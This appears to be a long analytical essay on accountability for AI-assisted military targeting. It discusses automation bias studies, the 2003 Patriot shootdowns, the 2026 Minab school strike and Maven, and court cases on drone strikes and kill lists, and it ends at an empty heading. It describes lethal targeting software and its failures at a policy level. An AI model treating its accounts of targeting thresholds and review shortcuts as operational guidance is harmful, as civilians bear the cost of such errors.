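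They add that a commander who delegated tasks to such a system should have used up almost all her judgement by the end of the day, or she delegated too much. This would be a poor test for a reviewer, because nobody can measure how much judgement she had left. It also seems risky, since an exhausted commander is less likely to notice when the software goes wrong. But a reviewer could check what she knew about the system, what alternatives she had, and what limits she set on where and when it could operate.

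The philosopher Uwe Peters replied to the parity objection in 2023 by looking at what people do after they give a reason. Someone who gives a reason usually commits themselves to acting consistently with it, and others criticise them if they don't. In follow-up experiments, participants who had defended the swapped photograph tended to choose that face later, so their reasons helped predict the later choice even though they did not explain the original one.

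A program that explains another model's outputs does not change how that model makes decisions. In one of Peters's examples, a model relies mainly on ethnicity to predict which prisoners will reoffend, and a second program wrongly explains the predictions by age. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A person who had publicly given age as the reason would feel some pressure to base future decisions on age.

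Peters's point applies to targeting too. If an officer says he approved a strike because he saw men carrying mortar tubes, his commander can hold him to that standard and ask him why if he approves a similar strike the next week without seeing any. But the commitment concerns future decisions, as Peters acknowledges, so it doesn't show that the officer gave his real reason for the first strike. The experiments with faces show that people can commit themselves to a reason they invented. Peters also expects the effect to be strongest where colleagues regularly check one another's decisions, as in medicine and the courts, and an officer who approves targets alone in 20 seconds gets little of that scrutiny.

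The people who run a machine can commit to a reason for its decisions, even though the machine can't. For example, an army could announce that its software will flag a building only if an analyst has seen a weapon there, and then write that rule into the software. The army can be held to that rule as an officer can be held to his word, although the model's score remains unexplained.

There are other grounds for treating software more strictly than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard of transparency. In targeting, the best reason for a double standard may be scale. A flaw in a model affects every case it scores, perhaps thousands in a week, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the cases he handles, and his colleagues may not share his prejudice.

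Parity does show that a reviewer need not reconstruct everything that happened inside the model. Reviewers can't reconstruct everything that happened in an officer's brain either, so they ask what evidence he had and check it. They can do the same for an attack that began with a score, provided there was evidence besides the score.

### Are people owed a reason for being killed?

Some critics of opaque weapons have an objection unrelated to review or error rates. They believe that killing someone based on an output nobody can explain wrongs that person, even if the output was correct. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, made a related argument in 2016 about autonomous weapons and human dignity. Responsible Statecraft traces the idea to Francis Lieber, who wrote a code of war for Abraham Lincoln's army in 1863. It reads Lieber as saying that anyone who kills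 in war must be able to account for what he did and to whom.

The obvious reply is that soldiers have never received a personal reason for being attacked. Gunners shelling a trench ten kilometres away don't know who is in it, and the law lets them attack enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers. Landmine victims receive no reason either. If killing without a personal reason is wrong, then so was most killing in past wars. A pacifist could accept that, but the objection would then apply to war in general rather than to software in particular.

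The reply works less well for people who aren't in uniform. The gunners have a general reason to fire on the soldier in the trench, and he knows what it is. If software picks out a man because of his phone calls and movements, nobody has a comparable reason to kill him until someone shows that he is a fighter, and a score of 85 doesn't show that. If he was a civilian, his family can reasonably ask how the mistake happened. An army with good records could answer much of that question even if it couldn't explain the model.

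Wood and Rebera discuss the older problem of the "naked soldier" in military ethics, an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sun. He is a legitimate target, but someone who sees him might hesitate to shoot. Software can identify him correctly but have no input for whatever would make a person hesitate. This suggests that many critics care less about whether the victim is owed a reason than about whether a human had the chance to spare him. A perfectly transparent weapon that fired automatically would also remove that chance, so explaining its outputs would not answer their objection.

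### The weakest premise

An officer who relied on an opaque output can usually still point to test results, footage or other intelligence as grounds for the attack, and a reviewer can check them. The premise that he cannot state any grounds is therefore the argument's weakest. The premise that a reviewer needs stated grounds is also too strong if it means that the officer must state them himself. If he dies the next day, a reviewer can still ask whether the information he had would have convinced a reasonable commander.

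Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. If the law requires reasonable grounds and an officer can offer none, a commander who reviews the proposal should refuse it, and that refusal is a successful review. After an attack, much depends on who has the burden of proof. A military inquiry can ask the officer to show that he had good grounds, but in a criminal trial prosecutors normally have to prove that he did not. He may then escape conviction if the system is too opaque for them to show that its output was unreliable.

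A narrower version of the argument holds. If nobody can tell how the model reaches its outputs, a reviewer may never learn that it flags people for a reason the army would reject, such as repairing phones, unless someone thinks to test for it. Evidence of reliability also can't replace reasons where testers have no right answers to compare with the software's outputs. They often lack them for whether someone belongs to an armed group, and always lack them for whether civilian harm is excessive. An officer who leaves either question to an opaque score will have no adequate grounds to show a reviewer, and his superiors could have known that before they gave him the software.

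## Review by commanders, and the Minab school strike

Some commanders approve or refuse attacks one at a time, after reading a file on the building or person to be attacked. Others approve settings, deciding beforehand what a system may shoot at, where and for how long, and then let it run. A warship's captain does this when he switches on the ship's anti-missile gun. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds, which leaves no time to read a file.

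An officer who approves a single attack has to find out whether a particular building really is an arms depot. The captain has to decide before anything appears on the radar, so he must judge what else the gun could misclassify as a missile and how much of it is likely to come past.

Many attacks involve two kinds of approval. A general sets a threshold and a casualty allowance, and officers then approve individual targets that meet them.

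### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired after getting no reply from the aircraft's identification equipment, which had probably failed.

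The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general threats, with little on spotting false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had an incomplete picture of the airspace. The crew made the final decision, but based it on a classification produced by settings that other people had chosen.

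A day later, a US F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to him, and he fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot system, and the missile damaged it but injured nobody.

The second fatal shooting came on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile on their screens and ordered the launchers made ready, but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The order and the automatic mode each made some sense separately, but nobody seems to have considered how they would combine.

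The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with dozens of Patriot batteries, and the Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error will kill someone. The Board also credited Patriot with eight successes and one probable success against nine ballistic missiles, so a commander who switched off the automatic mode might have lost soldiers on the ground instead.

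Iraq's air force never took off during the invasion, so almost every aircraft over the batteries was friendly. A commander who reviewed the settings again after a few days could have used that fact to narrow the criteria for aircraft. Commanders therefore have to repeat their approval of settings as a war goes on, just as an officer approving single attacks has to look at each new file.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent many years working on the Patriot missile system for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. His point also applies to people who approve targets one by one but don't know how to check what the software proposes.

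### Checking a machine's proposal

An officer needs an independent source to check a proposal. In a hypothetical example, a database is wrong about one building in 20, and an analyst looking at fresh drone footage would miss the mistake one time in 20. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, a wrong target gets past both in about one case in 400. If the analyst only rereads the database entry, it gets past in one case in 20, the same as with no analyst. Even five people who sign off on a target may all be relying on that one entry.

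Getting independent evidence takes time, because somebody has to move a drone, order a new satellite image or telephone a person who knows the town. An officer with two minutes can only read the file, so at most he can notice a contradiction within it.

The commander also needs to be able to refuse. This depends partly on the procedure. Some procedures require his approval before an attack, while others let it go ahead unless he objects, which is much riskier when he is tired or distracted. His ability to refuse also depends on the consequences he would face. The intelligence officer who told +972 Magazine that his superiors shouted at him for more targets may have had the formal right to reject one, but such pressure could have made that right hard to use.

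### Experiments on automation bias

People often follow a computer aid even when they have good evidence that it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using 80 students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had accurate gauges. Half also had a computer aid that told them when to act, and the researchers had warned them that it was not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

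*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes what is probably the largest experiment on a military question. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after receiving advice. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI system, and whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

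Participants who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers worse at checking software, at least for a while. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described. But the participants were members of the public, and most people have had far more contact with AI since the study, so the results are better evidence of how reliance changes with knowledge than of where today's officers fall in that pattern.

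In another 2024 paper, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to play drone operators. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, and their final answers about half the time.

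The participants were not soldiers, and nobody could die. They also had only their memories to rely on, which makes deferring to the robot more understandable. But one source said that approvals based on Lavender took 20 seconds, and an officer who has seen a file for that long isn't in a much better position.

None of these experiments measures how often a trained officer accepts a bad target in a real headquarters, where training and organisation can make a difference. Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), compared the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis air-defence system and attributed some of the risk of automation bias to how each service trained its crews and organised their work. A person's approval of a strike is therefore only weak evidence that anyone checked it.

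### How many people a proper check needs

Suppose an army wants to attack 1,000 targets in 24 hours and has ten teams to review them around the clock. Each team gets 100 targets, which leaves 14.4 minutes per target. If a proper check takes two hours, the review takes 2,000 team-hours, which requires 84 teams working without a break or 167 teams working 12-hour shifts.

This calculation is illustrative, because armies prepare many targets months or years in advance. If 900 of the 1,000 targets already had good files and needed only a ten-minute update, and the other 100 needed the full two hours, the work would drop to 350 team-hours, which fifteen teams could finish within 24 hours.

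The saving depends on the ten-minute update establishing whether anything has changed at the site since the file was made, which requires someone to look at a recent image. If the team only confirms that the file is complete, a mistake from ten years ago will remain, and the army will attack on the basis of old work that nobody has repeated.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, there were three missiles, and between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school at the time. Bloomberg later investigated and put the number of missiles at two.

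The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. Bloomberg's investigation, also published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), cites commercial satellite images showing that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

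Two main accounts explain why the United States attacked the school in Minab. One comes from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. The other comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which had no access to the inquiry and received no answer from the US government.

### What officials told Bloomberg

The officials described small failures that added up. The main US military intelligence database, which informs targeting, still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that analysts looked at the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

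The New York Times had reported some of this in March. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the newspaper's report that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, had worked out the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites the newspaper's further finding that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since a picture from 2019 should have shown the painted walls and the pitch. Perhaps the staff had a poorer or older image, or were not looking for a school.

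Centcom put the site into the Maven Smart System, along with other possible targets. Palantir's Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture for commanders and helps them coordinate operations, from choosing targets to directing forces. The New Indian Express cites a Washington Post report that Centcom used it in the Iran campaign to generate and prioritize targets. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans kept the final decision on what to attack.

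Through this process, the school became a recommended target for the first day. Before Maven, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and explain how each one served the operation's aims. The officials said Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the order to attack on this scale left less time to finalise each one.

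Under US doctrine, a target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders before a crew launches a weapon. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. As far as the published accounts show, all of these people relied on the same database entry, so their reviews tested it no more than rereading the database would have.

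According to the officials, some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes the software, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

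Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the target either. Such specialists map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. The Pentagon had built up teams of them after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Their review had become routine but was never mandatory, and the officials said Centcom had also decided not to involve its team in planning. The officials could not say whether a review by the team would have revealed the school.

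Their account is detailed and contains admissions the US government had good reason to avoid. But it is second-hand, because the inquiry's report is secret, and they chose what to disclose. Officials who opposed the cuts or distrusted Maven may have stressed those parts of the account.

### What the UN mission found

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, published its report on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would use. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* says that the experts interviewed 73 people inside and outside Iran and used satellite images, photographs and videos. This evidence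 was for the whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters.

According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base. The mission also found that the school had operated since 2016, and that its murals, signs and playgrounds made it easy to recognise from material publicly available before the attack. It concluded that the US failure to update its databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

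The mission does not seem to have relied on any findings about Maven to reach this conclusion. The duty to verify a target is the same whether software or an officer proposes it, so the mission could judge the failure without knowing what the software did.

The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on the finding of recklessness. Bloomberg's sources describe officers who were confident that the site was military, and someone sure of a target is not obviously aware of a substantial risk that it is a school. The 2019 analyst knew that the site had changed, but the people who approved the attack apparently never learned of it. But officers who rely on an old entry to attack a site next to a town may well know in general that such entries go out of date. Without the inquiry's interviews, an outsider can't tell which description fits the officers who approved this target.

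The UN mission said the United States had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Neither The Times of Israel nor Gulf News mentions this. If this is correct, the old database entry was only part of the reason for the attack, and somebody should also have checked the intelligence about the commander.

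Legal commentators disagree about the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's war-crime analysis, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Human Rights Watch had argued in March that the preliminary US findings already showed a violation of the laws of war, but it left the question of criminal intent to investigators. An army can break its duty to verify targets even if no individual has committed a crime.

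The White House said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither addressed how the school came to be on the list.

### How many people died

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to at least 175. The most detailed count comes from Minab's prosecutor, whose figures from early April appear in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), an article from an anti-war news site. He counted 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. By his count, more boys than girls died, although many early reports called it a girls' school.

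| Source of the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, quoted by DeCamp | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN mission, quoted by Opinio Juris | At least 156 | Not given |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Not given separately |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Gulf News | 168 | Most |
| Iranian authorities in March, quoted by Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | Not given |

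The higher death counts are mostly the earlier ones. This is common after an attack on a crowded building, when rescuers may count some victims twice or list missing people as dead. Several of the figures originally came from Iranian authorities. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and coffins, but nobody has published a complete independent count.

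### The inquiry since then

A general from outside the chain of command of those involved leads the Pentagon inquiry, an official told the US broadcaster NPR in remarks Lawfare quotes. This gives the investigator some independence, but the Pentagon still decides when anyone else may read the result. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. President Trump said the same month that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

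By then the inquiry was nearly finished, according to Bloomberg's sources. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officially, the investigation was still going on. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft contained a similar requirement. In mid-November, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considered US accountability under humanitarian law.

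A secret inquiry can still change how commanders work. Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. But people outside the Pentagon, including the families, can't tell from this whether the army has corrected the right fault.

### Was AI to blame?

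Many people would say that the strike resulted from human error, because people let a database entry go out of date, kept a warning in the wrong system and then approved the target. A source close to the White House, quoted in The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*, blamed the attack on "bad intel; old maps". No published evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school independently. The New Indian Express points out that neither the software nor several human reviews corrected the same wrong assumption.

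Armies also made this mistake before they had such software. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that his agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-supply office but had located it at the wrong address. The embassy had moved three years earlier, but the military's databases still listed it at the old site, so their checks missed the error. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but they did not lead anyone to stop the attack. Much of this resembles the Minab strike, although the weapons and the number of dead were different.

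The comparison is convincing about the origin of the error, but it doesn't show that Maven made no difference in 2026. The embassy bombing involved one badly prepared target, whereas Centcom had to prepare more than a thousand in a few days and probably could not have done so without software. Some staff also seem to have checked less because they thought Maven was checking for them, which is automation bias even if the program worked as designed. It is unknown whether Centcom would have spared the school without Maven. Planners with less capacity might have dropped it from the first day's list, or attacked it anyway, relying on the same old file.

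The officials describe a simple error in which the database listed a school as a military facility. A reviewer could have checked the listing against a recent photograph without knowing how Maven ranks targets, but no one is reported to have done so before the attack. The ranking itself may also have been faulty in a way that is hard to explain, and only the inquiry's records could show that.

A commander could have guarded against the known part of the failure, the old imagery, with a simple software rule that blocked any target whose newest image was more than, say, 90 days old until an analyst had looked at a new one. If the reports of seven-year-old imagery are right, that rule would have blocked the school as a target. It would also have blocked many valid targets, and with a thousand to attack on the first day, the commander would have had to decide whether to find more analysts or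 attack fewer places.

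## Civil and human rights courts

The families of the children killed in Minab can't read the Pentagon's report, so some of them may want to sue the United States. A civil court can award damages, question officials and order a government to produce documents. But judges first have to decide whether they may hear the case, and American courts have usually dismissed lawsuits over military strikes abroad at that stage.

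American judges dismiss lawsuits over attacks on four main grounds. The dispute may raise a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The claimant may lack standing, meaning that he hasn't shown an injury that the defendant caused or is about to cause. The government may be immune from the lawsuit, or it may withhold the evidence as a state secret. A judge can dismiss a case on any of these grounds without considering whether the attack was lawful.

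### Political questions

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in Africa, American missiles destroyed the El-Shifa factory in Sudan. President Clinton said the factory was associated with Osama bin Laden and produced an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory's owners said it made more than half the medicines used in Sudan. They lost a claim for $50 million in one court, and in another they asked for a declaration that the United States had broken international law by not compensating them. They also asked that court for a retraction of officials' statements linking them to bin Laden.

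The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States*, Griffith (2010) wrote for the majority that judges may decide whether the government had legal authority to act, but not whether an attack was wise or its factual grounds were correct. To rule that the strike was "mistaken and not justified", the judges would have had to invent a standard for how sure a president must be of his intelligence. The claim for a retraction also failed, because calling the officials' statements false would have meant rejecting the reasons for the strike. Griffith added that the court was not implying the attack was justified. Four of the nine judges agreed only with the result.

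Where to set a threshold in targeting software is much the same question as how sure a president must be, so an American judge who follows this ruling would probably leave the threshold to the government too.

A later case concerned four missiles that hit a group of men in the Yemeni village of Khashamir on 29 August 2012. They killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had just preached against al-Qaeda's attacks on civilians, and his relative Waleed, a policeman who had gone with him to meet three strangers. The family alleged that this was an American "signature strike", an attack on people whose names the attacker doesn't know but whose behaviour fits a suspicious pattern. They believed the United States had found the pattern in phone metadata, such as who called whom, when and from where. A Yemeni security official offered a relative US$100,000 and said it came from the American government,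 but took back that statement when the family asked for it in writing.

The family argued that the strike had not been urgently needed and that the risk to civilians had been excessive. In *Jaber v. United States*, Brown (2017) held for the same appeals court that the El-Shifa ruling barred courts from reviewing these questions. The court therefore treated proportionality, a legal rule, as a matter of policy. The family also cited the Obama administration's published rules for its own drone strikes, but Brown replied that a president can adopt rules without giving judges the power to enforce them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2017, according to the American Society of International Law.

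Brown also wrote a separate opinion criticising the precedent she had just applied. She thought it sensible for a president's one-time response to a single threat, but wholly inadequate for a standard procedure that the government will repeat hundreds or thousands of times. Her objection applies to targeting software too. She asked who would check the government's power if judges did not, calling congressional oversight "a joke" and finding "pitifully little oversight" within the executive branch.

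### Immunity

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress has consented to many kinds of lawsuit, with some exceptions, including one for combat.

Relatives of people killed when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California held that the case did not raise a political question, but dismissed it because the government had kept its immunity from suits over wartime combat. The judges extended that protection to the companies, so no court decided whether a design fault in Aegis had contributed to the deaths. The same reasoning could protect a company that supplies targeting software today.

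Suing officials personally rarely works either. In the Yemeni case, the government took the place of the named officials as defendant on most of the claims. The rest relied on a statute against torture and unlawful killing, and the trial judge thought that statute did not allow lawsuits against American officials.

### Two journalists and the kill list

*SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides from the US National Security Agency, describes a program that analysed mobile-phone metadata to find people whose travel, communications and daily routines resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. The slides labelled Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a member of a terrorist group because of his trips to Peshawar and Lahore.

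The Intercept (2015) published the story. The Committee to Protect Journalists pointed out in *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview the Taliban and other militants. A reporter who does this will have many of the same contacts as a courier. According to Dawn, the NSA declined to say how it used information about people SKYNET identified.

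In March 2017 Zaidan sued the US government with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria. Both believed they were on the "kill list". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* describes this as the popular name for the list of people the government thinks it is allowed to kill or capture under a law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zaidan cited SKYNET as evidence, while Kareem cited five explosions that had nearly killed him in Syria between June and August 2016, one of which he attributed to a Hellfire missile fired by a drone.

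In June 2018, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Zaidan v. Trump* that Zaidan had no standing. She let him cite the leaked material and assumed that SKYNET had listed him as a potential terrorist. But he had no facts connecting that list to the kill list, and he did not allege that the United States had attacked anyone SKYNET had identified. Only the government had the missing facts, which concerned what officials did with the program's results. Zaidan did not appeal.

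Kareem did better at first. Collyer thought it plausible, though not certain, that the United States had tried to kill him. The government claimed immunity, arguing that the law bars challenges to military authority exercised "in the field in time of war". She replied that officials had allegedly drawn up the list in Washington, and that the government had not identified the war.

She then applied the political question doctrine to each of his claims. She refused to decide whether officials had followed the procedure President Obama set in 2013, because it laid out steps but no test for who belonged on the list. She also refused to decide whether the listing broke various statutes, because that would have required her to judge the decision itself. But she allowed his constitutional claims to proceed. He was an American citizen asking for a chance to tell his government that he was a reporter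 before it killed him, and he was not asking her to judge any strike.

Two earlier lawsuits over targeted killing had failed. In 2010, Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the U.S. government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen and al-Qaeda leader in Yemen. Judge John Bates asked why officials needed a court's approval to wiretap an American abroad but not to kill one, but he dismissed the case. A U.S. drone killed Anwar the next year. His father sued again, and Judge Collyer held that the case did not raise a political question but that the law gave him no way to claim damages from the officials.

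After the 2018 ruling, the government offered to consider a written statement from Kareem. He declined and asked to see the government's information first so he could answer it. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege. Under a 1953 Supreme Court decision, it may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, and no private interest can outweigh that danger.

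In September 2019, Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the government's claim in *Kareem v. Haspel* after reading public and classified statements from the acting defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. The officials argued that a man who learns he is a target can hide, and that if he learns what the government knows about him, he may work out how it found out.

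Kareem suggested that only the judge and lawyers with security clearance should see the evidence, as happens in American criminal trials. Collyer refused, explaining that a prosecutor can drop charges to protect a secret, whereas the government was only defending itself in a civil case that Kareem had brought. Without the evidence, he couldn't prove that anyone had targeted him, so she dismissed the case.

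The appeals court replaced her ruling with one on different grounds. In *Kareem v. Haspel*, Henderson (2021) held that Kareem had lacked standing from the start. Several countries and armed groups were fighting around Idlib and Aleppo that summer, and Syria's government had often attacked journalists. Kareem's lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain the missile was a Hellfire, and it had hit a vehicle belonging to Kareem's colleagues, not the one he was in. Henderson wrote that if Kareem's account were enough, almost anyone with a phone, some contact with militants and several nearby explosions could sue. The three judges did not consider state secrets or political questions. The Supreme Court refused to take the case in November 2021, according to the campaign group Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* (2021).

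Henderson's point about near misses is reasonable, because a court can't investigate every explosion in a civil war. But it leaves a citizen who is on the list with almost no way to show that he is on it while he is alive.

No judge in either case examined an algorithm or had to decide whether anyone could understand one. Zaidan needed to know whether officials had used SKYNET's results to choose people to kill. Kareem needed to know whether his name was on the list and who had fired the missiles. An official with access to the right files could probably have answered these questions without knowing anything about machine learning.

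### Courts that do review attacks

Courts elsewhere have gone further, though they have not all reviewed the same thing. In her separate opinion, Brown mentioned Israel's Supreme Court, which ruled on targeted killings in December 2006. Two human rights groups had challenged the government's policy of killing suspected militants in the occupied territories. The government argued that courts should not review the policy. In an opinion by its former president, Aharon Barak, the court disagreed because the case concerned the right to life and the law of armed conflict.

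The judges refused to declare the policy always lawful or always unlawful, and set conditions for each attack:

- The army must have well-founded information that the person is taking a direct part in hostilities, and it bears a heavy burden of proof.
- It may not kill him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, without too much risk to soldiers or civilians.
- The expected harm to other civilians must be proportionate.
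- Afterwards, an independent body must investigate whether the army identified the right person and what happened in the attack.

In a case that took almost five years, the court reviewed the rule rather than any particular killing. It left military judgement to commanders but said judges could ask whether a reasonable commander would have made the same decision.

The duty to investigate was hard to carry out even for a single strike. In 2002 Israel dropped a one-tonne bomb on the house of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, killing him and at least a dozen other people, many of them children. A government-appointed commission reported in 2011 that poor intelligence had led planners to underestimate the harm to civilians, and it recommended no prosecutions. Even at one month per attack, a commission would need 83 years to investigate 1,000 attacks. An army that uses software to attack thousands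 of people would have to investigate much faster, or examine a sample of attacks and the software settings they shared.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears cases against members of the Council of Europe, has reviewed the investigation of an attack in one case and an attack itself in another. In September 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The strike killed dozens of people, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed their case because the colonel had repeatedly checked with an informant and believed that only fighters were at the site. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had done so adequately. It did not rule on whether the strike was lawful, because Hanan had complained only about the investigation.

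In July 2025, the same court ruled on attacks themselves in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. The case covered Russia's conduct in Ukraine from 2014, including the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 and killed 298 people. The judges had no explanation from the missile crew, but thought that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They still found Russia responsible for violating the passengers' right to life, because there was no sign that anyone had taken proper steps to identify the target.

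This is good evidence that a court can judge an attack without the attacker's reasons. The court also changed its position. In an earlier case between Georgia and Russia, it had held that a state's human rights duties generally did not cover people abroad during active fighting. Its rulings have limited effect, though, because the United States and Israel do not belong to the Council of Europe, and Russia, which left in 2022, does not comply.

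Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also ruled on the strike in Khashamir. Two Yemenis who had lost relatives in it argued that Germany had to act because signals for American drones pass through a satellite relay station at Ramstein, a US air base in Germany. In July 2025 the judges held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient connection to its own authority and a serious danger that another state is systematically violating international law. They did not decide whether the relay station was a sufficient connection. They ruled against the Yemenis because they saw no such danger, and they gave the German government considerable freedom to assess American practice.

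The courts therefore reviewed Germany's duty and, loosely, a general pattern of strikes, without deciding whether the 2012 attack had been lawful. The requirement of a systematic violation may suit cases involving targeting software. A family can rarely prove a pattern from one death, but a software threshold that regularly puts civilians on a target list affects every attack that relies on it.

### The double black box

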